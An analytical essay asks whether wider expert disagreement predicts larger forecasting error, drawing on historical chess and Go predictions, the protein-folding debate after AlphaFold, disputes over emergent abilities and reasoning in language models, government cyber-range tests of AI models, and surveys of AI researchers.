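A better way to distinguish these causes of heated disagreement is to see what changes people's minds. Better evidence should narrow a dispute caused by conflicting evidence, while a dispute caused by money or identity should mostly continue. In the 2022 tournament, few people changed their views on extinction risk, even though the organisers paid them to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about that risk, and traced many of their differences to views of the world that went well beyond AI. But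 these people mainly exchanged arguments, and new evidence about extinction was unlikely to emerge during their discussions.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have shifted somewhat more. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

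## Do experts err together? Chess and Go

Chess and Go are useful for checking whether experts are more likely to be wrong when they disagree. A match between a person and a machine has a clear result on a known date, while arguments about extinction or the job market can go on for decades. In both games, experts had predicted when a computer would beat the best human player. This happened in 1997 in chess and in 2016 in Go.

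Forecasters disagreed more about chess than about Go, but they were further off about Go. This is closer to the opposite of what we would expect if more disagreement meant more error. In 1989, chess specialists gave forecasts decades apart, but their median was off by about three years. In 2014, the best-known Go forecasts agreed that a computer champion was about ten years away, and it took less than two.

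### Early chess forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the most famous forecast about computer chess in 1957. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). The forecast was thirty years too early, and they had little evidence for it. By their own account, one program played a fair game of checkers and several others could play rudimentary chess.

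Quotations collected in Winter's *Chess and Computers* show that chess players disagreed about what machines could achieve. In 1963 three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Yuri Averbakh thought that a machine would be able to compete with grandmasters in about 35 years. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, thought a machine could not outplay a man, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human imagination. David Bronstein expected separate championships for men and machines.

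Averbakh was about ten years too cautious, since a machine first beat a grandmaster in a major tournament in 1988. Bronstein was right that people and programs would compete for separate titles. Smyslov changed his mind in 2004, after a computer found many mistakes in a game he had considered one of his best.

Some forecasts included conditions that make them hard to score. Also in 1963, the American writers I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg expected humans to keep the title for centuries, unless someone built a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain". IBM later built a machine that could examine 200 million positions a second. Horowitz and Rothenberg were wrong about the centuries, but they had allowed for such a machine.

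The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known sceptic. In a 1965 report, two years before Simon's deadline, he pointed out that no program yet played even decent amateur chess. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his critics treated the loss as a refutation. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* still lists him as arguing that computers could not play competent chess.

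That reading is unfair to Dreyfus. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found the report's criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct. Dreyfus often called things impossible for a "digital computer", but he made clear elsewhere that he meant one programmed with the methods of the time. He sometimes went too far, though. *AI prediction case study 2* quotes him as saying that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines.

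In 1968 John McCarthy, a founder of AI, told the Scottish chess master David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. According to Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Levy won in 1978, although the program took a game from him. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he won a second, five-year bet in 1984 and lost 0–4 to the chess machine Deep Thought in 1989.

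McCarthy and Michie were therefore at least eleven years too early. Levy was right about the ten years but wrong about the longer run, as he admitted soon after winning. In a 1979 interview quoted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he said that ten years earlier he would have called the idea of a computer world champion nonsense, but that he was now certain there would be one. The bet's outcome showed none of this, because it depended only on whether one event happened before one date.

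Other experts remained divided. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a panel at a 1984 computing conference that disagreed about whether a computer would ever beat the top human player. Deep Blue did it thirteen years later. Readers would have been right to conclude from the panel's split that the question was open, but anyone who concluded that nothing was likely to happen soon would have had little time to prepare.

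### What the specialists expected in 1989

By the late 1980s, programs were beating strong chess players. In January 1988, when asked whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, answered "No way". Ten months later, the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen at a tournament in California (Scientific American, 1990). Yet in 1989 Kasparov told a French magazine that no machine would ever beat him.

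Some of the people building the machines were just as confident that computers would soon outplay the world champion. Keene (1989), in *Computer slayer*, reported that Hans Berliner, who led a rival chess project, expected this within four years. Michie, who had lost money on the Levy bet, was now more cautious. He thought the style of play Levy had pioneered to exploit the machines' weaknesses might still work against them.

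In 1989 David Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn asked 43 computer scientists and strong players at the World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, Canada, in what year a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. They printed the answers in a book, and an online discussion, Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993), summarizes them. One reader estimated from the printed list that the median was about 2000. The mean, excluding anyone who said never, was 2005.

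The summary also names five of the people who answered:

| Forecaster | Year given in 1989 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Thought | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Larry Kaufman, chess master and programmer | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Robert Hyatt, author of the program Cray Blitz | 2000 | 3 years late |
| David Levy | 2014 | 17 years late |
| David Cahlander, computer scientist | never | wrong |

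These five answers range from 1994 to never, which includes the true year, 1997. The spread correctly suggested that individual forecasters could be far off, but it was a poor guide to the median's error, because some people guessed too early and others too late.

Levy's own estimate is odd because he had already made a better one. In 1986 he plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached the world champion's level in 1994. Three years later, he personally estimated 2014. A program beat the world champion in 1997, three years after the date from his graph and seventeen years before his personal estimate.

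The people in the 1993 discussion did worse than the Edmonton group, although they were four years closer to the event. Eight of them named a year, made a bet that implied one, or said never. If Hyatt's answer of 2010 to 2020 is counted as 2015, the middle half of their answers runs from about 1995 to 2017, a span of 22 years. The median lies between 2003 and 2008, roughly eight years late. Most of the eight were enthusiasts with no special expertise, but Hyatt was an expert, and his forecast had moved further from the correct year.

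Hyatt said he changed his forecast because his program could not judge isolated passed pawns, which are pawns with no friendly pawns beside them and no enemy pawns able to stop them. Such a pawn can win the game or become a burden. A person can usually see which, but the program could not search far enough ahead to find out. He concluded that programs needed much better chess knowledge before they could challenge Kasparov. He was right about the weakness, but a machine won in spite of it much sooner than he expected.

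### Deep Blue and the meaning of its win

IBM hired the Deep Thought team and built a successor, Deep Blue. In February 1996 it won its first game against Kasparov but lost the match 4–2. In May 1997, after a year of improvements, it won the rematch 3½–2½.

*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) contains two expert reactions that disagree about how Deep Blue won. Yasser Seirawan, a leading American grandmaster who had expected Kasparov to win easily, attributed the result to brute calculation and Kasparov's poor preparation. Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata, writing forty years after Simon's own forecast, thought better chess knowledge explained most of Deep Blue's improvement.

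Simon and Munakata calculated that the doubling of Deep Blue's speed between the matches let it look only about half a step further ahead. After discarding unpromising lines, the program had about four or five moves to consider at each step, so looking one step further took four or five times as much work. Yet grandmasters who watched the match thought the quality of the play had changed, and in particular that the machine now handled different types of position differently. Simon and Munakata inferred that the team had changed the program to weigh pieces according to the position.

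This is good evidence about the change from 1996 to 1997, but it doesn't show that knowledge mattered more than speed overall. A machine with the same knowledge and a thousandth of the speed would have been far weaker. Simon also had a stake in the answer, since he had spent much of his career arguing that expertise depends on recognising patterns.

Even the date of the event is open to argument. Levy (1997) reviewed the old forecasts after the match and placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, without ranking it clearly first. A six-game match is too short to establish a clear ranking, since two equally strong players who draw half their games would each win such a match 39% of the time. Three matches between leading players and programs in 2002 and 2003 were tied, and programs won decisively in 2005 and 2006. If "able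 to defeat the champion" means being clearly stronger, the Edmonton mean of 2005 was about right and the median of 2000 was too early.

The specialists whose forecasts fell in the middle of the 1989 survey came much closer to the right date than Simon did in 1957 or Kasparov did in 1989. Hsu and his colleagues were right that fast search on special hardware could reach the champion's level, with help from a good deal of chess knowledge. The early optimists were most wrong about what a win would mean. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field according to which many of them believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Deep Blue could only play chess, which was much closer to what Dreyfus would have expected.

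### Go forecasts before AlphaGo

After 1997, Go became the standard example of a game that computers could not play well. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. A player usually has around 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. It is also much harder to write a rule for judging who is ahead, because the value of a stone depends on distant parts of the board. Shortly after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go.

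The same year, the programmer Darren Cook bet the computer scientist John Tromp $1,000 that a program would beat Tromp, a strong amateur player, by the end of 2010. Tromp won the deciding match 4–0 in the last days of that year. In January 2012 he lost 3–1 to a different program, Zen, so the prediction Cook had made almost fifteen years earlier was off by only about a year.

Cook came that close largely because of Monte Carlo tree search, which the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. In this method, a program judges a move by playing out many games from it, partly at random, and counting how often the program wins, so it no longer needed a rule for judging who was ahead. Go programs improved quickly from weak to strong amateur level, and then more steadily.

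In spring 2014 Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a Japanese professional who had given it a four-stone head start. When *Wired* asked Coulom how long it would take a program to win without a head start, he said maybe ten years, adding that he did not like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the same figure that year in his book *Superintelligence*, reasoning that Go programs had been gaining about one amateur rank a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade.

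In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games. DeepMind kept the result secret until January 2016, when its paper in *Nature* described the win as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. DeepMind also announced a match in March against Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had been among the world's best players for more than ten years.

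AlphaGo won the match 4–1, though most of the experts who commented beforehand had still expected Lee to win. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist whose program had solved checkers, also backed him. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side an equal chance.

The professionals were confident because they had studied AlphaGo's five published games against Fan Hui and thought Lee could beat that level of play. But those games were five months old, and DeepMind had been training AlphaGo ever since. Only DeepMind's staff had seen the newer version play. The professionals' opinions were all based on the same five games, so their agreement added little evidence.

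### Comparing spread with error

Some of these forecasts are specific enough to compare. For forecasts of a year, the error is the gap between the middle answer and the year the event happened.

| Forecasts | Spread | Middle answer | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 43 specialists and players, 1989 | 1994 to never, among those named | about 2000 | 1997 | 3 years late |
| Chess, 8 people online, 1993 | 1994 to never | 2003 to 2008 | 1997 | about 8 years late |
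| Go, Coulom and Bostrom, 2014 | none | about 2024 | 2016 | 8 years late |
| Go, Lee Sedol match, early 2016 | from an even chance to a 5–0 win for Lee | Lee wins | AlphaGo won 4–1 | wrong winner |

The online chess group and the two Go forecasters missed by about the same number of years, although the chess group's answers were decades apart and the Go forecasters' were identical. In these cases, the spread of answers was a poor guide to the size of the error. It was a better guide to whether the truth could lie far from the middle answer. Both chess groups included people who expected a computer to win within a few years, so a reader of all the answers would have seen that possibility, while a reader of the 2014 Go forecasts would not have.

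The Go error also looks worse relative to the time that remained. The Edmonton group's median implied a wait of eleven years, and the actual wait was eight. The Go forecasters expected ten years, but the event came in less than two, so anyone relying on their forecast would have had about a fifth of the preparation time they had planned for.

This counts against treating agreement as a sign of safety, but the Go experts were less united than the table suggests. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, known for Deep Blue, wrote in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that a champion-level Go machine was possible within ten years, or by 2017, a year after AlphaGo's win. Adding his forecast to the other two widens the spread to seven years and leaves the median at 2024.

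### Why the Go forecasters missed together

Coulom and Bostrom each made small errors of their own, but they shared a large one, which was to expect the progress of existing programs to continue. Bostrom's figure of one rank a year fairly described the progress of programs based on tree search. AlphaGo kept the tree search but added neural networks. One had learned from about 30 million positions in human games which moves a strong player would consider, and another had learned to estimate who was winning. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, so the trend in those programs' ranks no longer showed how strong the best program was.

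Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described this kind of mistake in 1963. He warned, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that people who extrapolate from past trends end up "predicting faster railroad trains" and overlook the airplane. Shannon also thought forecasters tend to assume linear progress when technology grows exponentially, which would make them too cautious even without a new invention.

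Extending a trend worked much better for chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the rating of the best program tested by a Swedish association each year from 1984 to 2018. It found no jump equal to ten years of normal progress. The largest notable jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress and came partly from faster computers in the tests. Deep Blue was a better version of the kind of machine Levy had plotted in 1986, so extending a line through the older machines gave nearly the right year.

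Simon and Newell made the opposite mistake by reasoning in a similar way. They saw simple programs improve quickly and assumed that the same approach would eventually reach champion level. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 magazine article that calls this the "first-step fallacy", in which researchers succeed with a simple system and then find that the next step is much harder. So when experts rely on the same trend, their agreement doesn't show whether their forecasts are too early or too late. It may be more useful to ask them what would have to stay the same for their forecasts to hold, and watch for signs that it has changed.

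For Go, there were public signs of progress. In December 2014, about seven months after Coulom's interview, two research groups published papers on neural networks that could predict experts' moves. One of the groups included people who went on to build AlphaGo. A specialist asked again in early 2015 might have given a shorter estimate, but nobody seems to have surveyed specialists then.

Two games are too few to establish how often experts err together. Both are also well-known examples because machines won. Researchers have presumably agreed many times that some task was far beyond computers and been right, but such forecasts rarely attract attention. Striking quotations are also more likely to survive, and Muehlhauser found that people often exaggerate the early forecasts by quoting them out of context. The Edmonton survey is the only evidence here from a defined group answering the same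 question at the same time, and even its respondents had chosen to attend a computer chess championship.

Hindsight also makes the right forecasters look easier to identify than they were. Muehlhauser guessed that with more than forty hours of study in the 1960s, he would have sided with the sceptics, but admitted that he could not know how Dreyfus would read to someone unaware of the next fifty years. Hsu gave the most accurate date for a machine's win at Go, but he expected it to win by brute force, as Deep Blue had, and AlphaGo won mainly because of what its networks had learned. A careful reader in 2014 could have found good grounds to reject Hsu's reasoning, and would have rejected his date too.

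## Do experts dispute facts or words? Protein folding and language models

Chess specialists who agreed on every result could still disagree about whether computers beat humans in 1997 or in 2005, because some meant winning a match and others meant being clearly stronger than the champion. Experts on newer systems may also mean different things by "solved", "reason" or "hack". If so, agreeing on definitions would remove some of their disagreement.

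Experts argued for years about whether AI had solved protein folding, even though they all had the same measurements from a contest that most of them trusted.

### A blind contest for protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines its function. Around 1960, experiments showed that a purified protein can fold by itself in salty water, so the sequence of amino acids must contain the information that determines the shape. Working out the shape from the sequence is hard. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical chain could take 10³⁰⁰ different shapes, and finding a protein's actual shape in a laboratory can take years.

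Since 1994, researchers have tested their prediction methods every two years in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out but not published, or are about to work out. They release only the sequences. Research teams usually have three weeks to send in predicted structures, which independent assessors compare with the measured ones.

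The main score runs from 0 to 100. Assessors line up the predicted and measured structures and calculate the share of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom). The score is the average of the four shares. If 70% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 97% within 4 and 99% within 8, the prediction scores 89. A prediction that scores above 50 usually has the overall fold right. A score of about 90 counts as competitive with experiment, since measured structures contain errors too.

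In 2018 the best predictions for the hardest proteins scored a little over 60. Two years later AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 on all the proteins and 87.0 on the hardest group, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). The organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, reported in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021) that scores passed 90 on about two thirds of the 96 targets. Ninety-seven groups took part, and others beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets. Some of the remaining error may have been in the experiments. For one low-scoring protein, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did.

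### Who said the problem was solved

Nature's *After AlphaFold* quotes John Moult, who co-founded the contest, as saying, "In some sense, the problem is solved." In their written account, the organisers were more exact, calling the results a solution to the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins. DeepMind also listed what was left to learn, including how several proteins fit together and how they interact with DNA and small molecules.

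A later editorial in *Science* treated the problem as solved, and four structural biologists wrote in to disagree. In *The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved*, Moore, Hendrickson and colleagues (2022) accepted that the new methods were far better than earlier ones, but thought that solving the problem meant predicting structures "starting from first principles based on the underlying physics and chemistry". Two more articles, published in December 2022, seemed to contradict each other. In *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*, Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022) declared the prediction problem solved, while in *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022) argued that the folding problem was still open. The crystallographer John Helliwell summed up the situation in a title, *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*.

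Read closely, these authors were mostly scoring different claims.

**Predicting the structure of a single protein.** Nobody in the dispute denied the contest scores, but Moore and colleagues questioned how good they were, because AlphaFold's typical error of about 1 ångström matched only very blurry experimental structures. The organisers had called similar accuracy competitive with experiment. Both statements can be true, because a score of 90 corresponds to an average error of about 1.5 ångströms, which is small enough to get the backbone right but much larger than the error in a good crystal structure. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the 2024 chemistry prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind "for protein structure prediction" (*The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024*, 2024), which was the claim with the least opposition.

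Chen and colleagues compared AlphaFold's users to people who skip to the last scene of a film and know how it ends but not why. AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 known structures, which are the end results of folding. The organisers did not claim that it explained how a protein chain folds.

There is a related factual dispute, though, about whether such networks have also learned some physics. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, tested this on four newer models that predict how a protein holds a small molecule, including AlphaFold 3. They took a protein that binds the molecule ATP and replaced the amino acids around the binding site, first with tiny ones that removed most of the contacts and then with bulky ones that filled the space. ATP should no longer have fitted, but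 the models largely kept putting it there. This is good evidence that they had memorised where ATP usually goes, but it doesn't show that they had learned no physics, since the altered proteins were unlike anything in their training data.

Some proteins switch between folds, and others have no fixed shape until they meet a partner. Lane, in *Protein structure prediction has reached the single-structure frontier*, argued that AlphaFold 2 and similar programs were limited because they predicted one structure rather than a range. Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) measured this limitation in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. AlphaFold found both shapes for 35% of the fold-switching proteins it had probably seen in training, but for only one of seven it had not seen. The critics had a point about what AlphaFold could do, and it would have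 held even if everyone had agreed on terms.

**Finding drugs.** DeepMind hoped its predictions would help drug developers, but Moore and colleagues thought the predictions alone were not accurate enough for designing drugs around a protein's structure. Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain* pointed out early on that even a perfect structure leaves most of the work undone. How much AI will contribute to drug discovery is still uncertain in 2026, and the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed widely about what share of new drug sales will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040.

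So experts surveyed in 2022 on the question "Is protein folding solved?" would have been split. Surveyed on these claims one at a time, they would probably have nearly agreed on the first two and had some real doubt about the other two. An outsider who took the split for uncertainty about AlphaFold's accuracy would have been badly mistaken.

The word still mattered, because a funder who heard that the problem was solved might well have stopped paying for research on folding. Chen and colleagues wanted that funding to continue, and they ended by warning that this was no time to stop the search. Both sides therefore had a reason to defend their definition, which helps explain why the argument lasted so long after the scores were known.

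The contest did settle one disagreement about facts. In 2008 the organisers had added a category for improving rough predictions, because they assumed that methods based on known structures would eventually stall and that only simulating the physics could reach atomic accuracy. After the 2020 results, Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that this assumption seemed to be wrong. They could tell because the contest had been measuring the accuracy of predictions for years.

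### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

Language model researchers have no contest of that standing, and their disputes have been harder to settle. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called such abilities emergent. The finding worried people who work on safety, because it suggested that a dangerous ability could appear without warning in the next model.

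Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as right only if all of them are right. A model that gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Symbols right | Whole answers right |
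|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If only fully correct answers count, a model that improves steadily from 50% to 99% accuracy on single symbols will score near zero on long answers for some time, then improve sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic problems by how many digits were wrong, the sudden jumps became smooth improvement. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

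Both sides accepted the same data, and each was right about its own measure. The smooth score is better for forecasting the next model because it gives earlier warning, while scoring the whole answer is better for judging whether a model can do the job, since a program with one wrong line may not run. But part of the dispute was factual. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text and found that on some tasks, even under smooth scoring, performance stayed at chance until the models' text prediction reached a certain level. The critics' explanation therefore covers many of the jumps but probably not all.

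### The Illusion of Thinking

The same arithmetic came up again in June 2025, in a much angrier argument. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave puzzles to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 moves and fifteen take 32,767. The researchers reported that the models coped with a few disks but failed almost completely beyond about eight. The models also wrote less working once the puzzles were too hard. The researchers took this as a breakdown in reasoning.

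*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test measured whether a model could write out a long list of moves. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, so a longer solution takes more work but is no harder to find. In tests the paper called preliminary, several models did very well with fifteen disks when asked for a short program that prints the solution instead of the moves. The result is also less impressive than it sounds, because the program appears in many textbooks and a model could have written it from memory.

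Critics also suggested that the models had made a chance mistake somewhere in a long list of moves, since they choose each word partly at random. Shojaee and colleagues responded by removing the randomness from one model, DeepSeek-R1. It then failed at eight disks, whereas it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with the randomness and failed at nine disks.

That answer is weaker than it looks. A model that makes each move correctly 99.3% of the time, with independent errors, would solve about 17% of eight-disk puzzles and only 3% of nine-disk ones, so occasional slips would produce much the same collapse. Removing the randomness doesn't remove the slips either, because a model that always makes the wrong move in one position out of 150 will fail on a 255-move puzzle every time.

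Their better evidence came from a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river, where the models failed on a version that takes only 11 moves. Length can't explain that failure, because a model would have to get about one move in four wrong to fail 95% of the time through slips alone.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both puzzles a month later, and each side could find some support in its results. Some of the larger river puzzles in the Apple study had no solution, and the models solved puzzles with more than a hundred pairs when a solution existed. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time.

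Newer models have since replaced all those in the study. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its models, of a conjecture in analysis that had been open since 1991 (described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't get through long chains of reasoning. It doesn't refute the narrower finding that certain models in 2025 made mistakes in long lists of simple moves. People who think real reasoning requires following a known rule without error can still say those models didn't reason, but that is a claim about what "reasoning" means.

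### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

The argument over Claude Mythos Preview was more about facts. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their systems. Some people took the announcement as a serious warning and others as clever marketing.

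The same month, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The network was weakly defended. A believer could say that the model had carried out a complete attack, and a sceptic could say that it had not shown it could attack a well-run company. Both would be right, and they would not disagree about anything the institute measured.

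In this case, though, it was easy to say what would change the sceptic's mind, and within eight months the institute had done much of it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes a network that the institute had hardened without planting a way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than intended.

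Anyone who said in April that AI could not break into a hardened network should therefore concede that it can, at least when the network has no active defenders. The later tests are weaker evidence of who was right about Mythos Preview, because they tested other models. But they show that the gap the sceptics pointed to was a poor reason to expect much time to prepare.

### Counting the kinds of disagreement

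These cases were chosen because people argued about them, so they can't show how often experts in general are disputing words. Koçak and colleagues tried to count in their study of podcast interviews about AI risk. They sorted each root disagreement, the point where two opposing arguments first part ways, into one of five kinds:

- factual, about what is or was the case
- forecasting, about what will happen
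- causal, about what leads to what
- definitional, about what a word covers
- evaluative, about what is good or bad

For the debate on whether AI threatens human survival, the paper's original and revised versions give these shares:

| Kind of disagreement | Original version | Revised version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 40% |
| Forecasting | 27% | 26% |
| Factual | 19% | 19% |
| Definitional | 17% | 4% |
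| Evaluative | 1% | 11% |

On either count, disputes over words are a minority. In the debate about jobs, they are only 0.2% in the revised version, and nearly half of the root disagreements are about forecasts. If these figures are right, most of the disagreement about AI risk would remain even if everyone agreed on terms.

But the definitional share, the figure that matters most here, fell by three quarters between versions. Koçak and colleagues had added more episodes and reworked their procedure, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the guests and how much from the coding. The boundaries between kinds of disagreement are also blurred. In the example that compares Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, the models recorded one causal disagreement, about whether good AI systems could counter bad ones, and one factual disagreement, about whether countermeasures always emerge. Both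 rest on the same remark by Yampolskiy that an existential disaster allows no second chance, so a human reader might well have counted them as one.

Three language models did the coding, two of them separately and a third combining their work. They learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people with different training. Koçak and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, in which language models tended to attribute too many conflicts to differences over causes, the largest category in both versions. Two doctoral students checked the revised output and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation. That supports the first step, extracting what each guest argued, but the reported check doesn't cover the later classification of the disagreements.

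Pairing the conclusions can also hide differences in how people use words. The revised analysis compares 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, in 7,477 pairs, but most of these people were not answering each other. Two guests who use "superintelligence" in different senses may never find out, and neither transcript would show the difference. In the original version, speakers had left about half of the definitional premises unstated. The study is therefore decent evidence that causes and forecasts matter a great deal in arguments about AI risk, but weak evidence that words matter little, especially in disputes over what an existing model can do.

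### Writing down what would settle it

To find out whether a dispute is about the system, an outsider can skip classifying the dispute and just ask each side to write down, in advance, an observation that would make it concede. Adversarial collaborations, in which opponents plan research together, start in a similar way.

| Claim | Observation that would settle it | Would both sides accept it? |
|---|---|---|
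| AI can predict the shape of a single protein | A score above 90 on most targets in a blind contest | Largely yes, and it happened in 2020 |
| AI has solved protein folding | None until the sides agree what "solved" means | No |
| AI models have learned the physics of binding | They stop placing a molecule in a site that can no longer hold it | Perhaps, as one test among several |
| Abilities appear suddenly | A jump under a scoring rule chosen beforehand | Yes, once they choose the rule |
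| Language models really reason | None on offer | No |
| AI can break into a hardened, undefended network | An unaided break-in where nobody planted a way in | Probably, and it happened in 2026 |

If both sides name the same observation that would narrow their disagreement, the spread of their opinions is about the system. It reflects how unsure they are, between them, of what the test will show, and they can run the test. If neither side can name such an observation, no result would narrow the spread, so its width can't be evidence about the system. It may still reflect how the experts use a word, what they value or what they hope to gain.

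The test is harder to apply to capability than the table suggests. A sceptic can easily name a success that would be convincing. A believer who claims only that "this model can do the task" can't so easily name a failure that would refute it, because better elicitation might reverse the result. A failure could refute a more limited claim, such as "this model can do the task within three weeks, with these tools and this budget". CASP works partly because its deadline sets such a limit.

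A dispute can be real even if the people in it can't immediately name an observation that would settle it. Marc Andreessen, an investor who dismisses the danger of extinction from AI, complained on one of the podcasts that the people who warn of it offer no testable hypotheses. The complaint is fair, but it applies to him too unless he can say what observation would make him worry. An observation could settle some of these questions, but it would come too late to be useful. For others, Koçak and colleagues think research could narrow the range of plausible answers without settling the question.

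People can also agree on which observation would settle their dispute and then refuse to concede when they see it. Writing the agreement down beforehand doesn't prevent this, but it lets others see that someone has broken it.

Anthropic could have tried this with the 18 staff members it asked about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and 17 didn't. Anthropic could have asked each of them to predict how the model would do if it were given a new recruit's assignments for three months, with no more help than a recruit would get. If they all made the same prediction, they disagreed only about what "replace" means. If their predictions differed, running the trial would show who was right.

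## Does wider disagreement go with larger error in AI forecasts?

A forecast that names a date and a measurable result can be tested when that date arrives. Many AI forecasts have now come due, so we can check whether the outcomes fell within the experts' range and whether the experts were further off when they disagreed more. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first large survey of AI experts, noted that respondents expected many milestones within a decade, which would give "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts".

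### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked people who had published at two leading AI conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. She got 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. Alexander graded the forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and was impressed. By his count the median answer was too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one outcome fell outside the experts' 90% interval. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not.

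Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same questions and mostly new people, and the 738 respondents' forecasts were much worse. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median forecast and eight outside the 90% interval. Three of the nine had already been reached when Grace asked. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended, reached five others that the researchers had predicted were four to ten years away.

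| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for a standard sorting method | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
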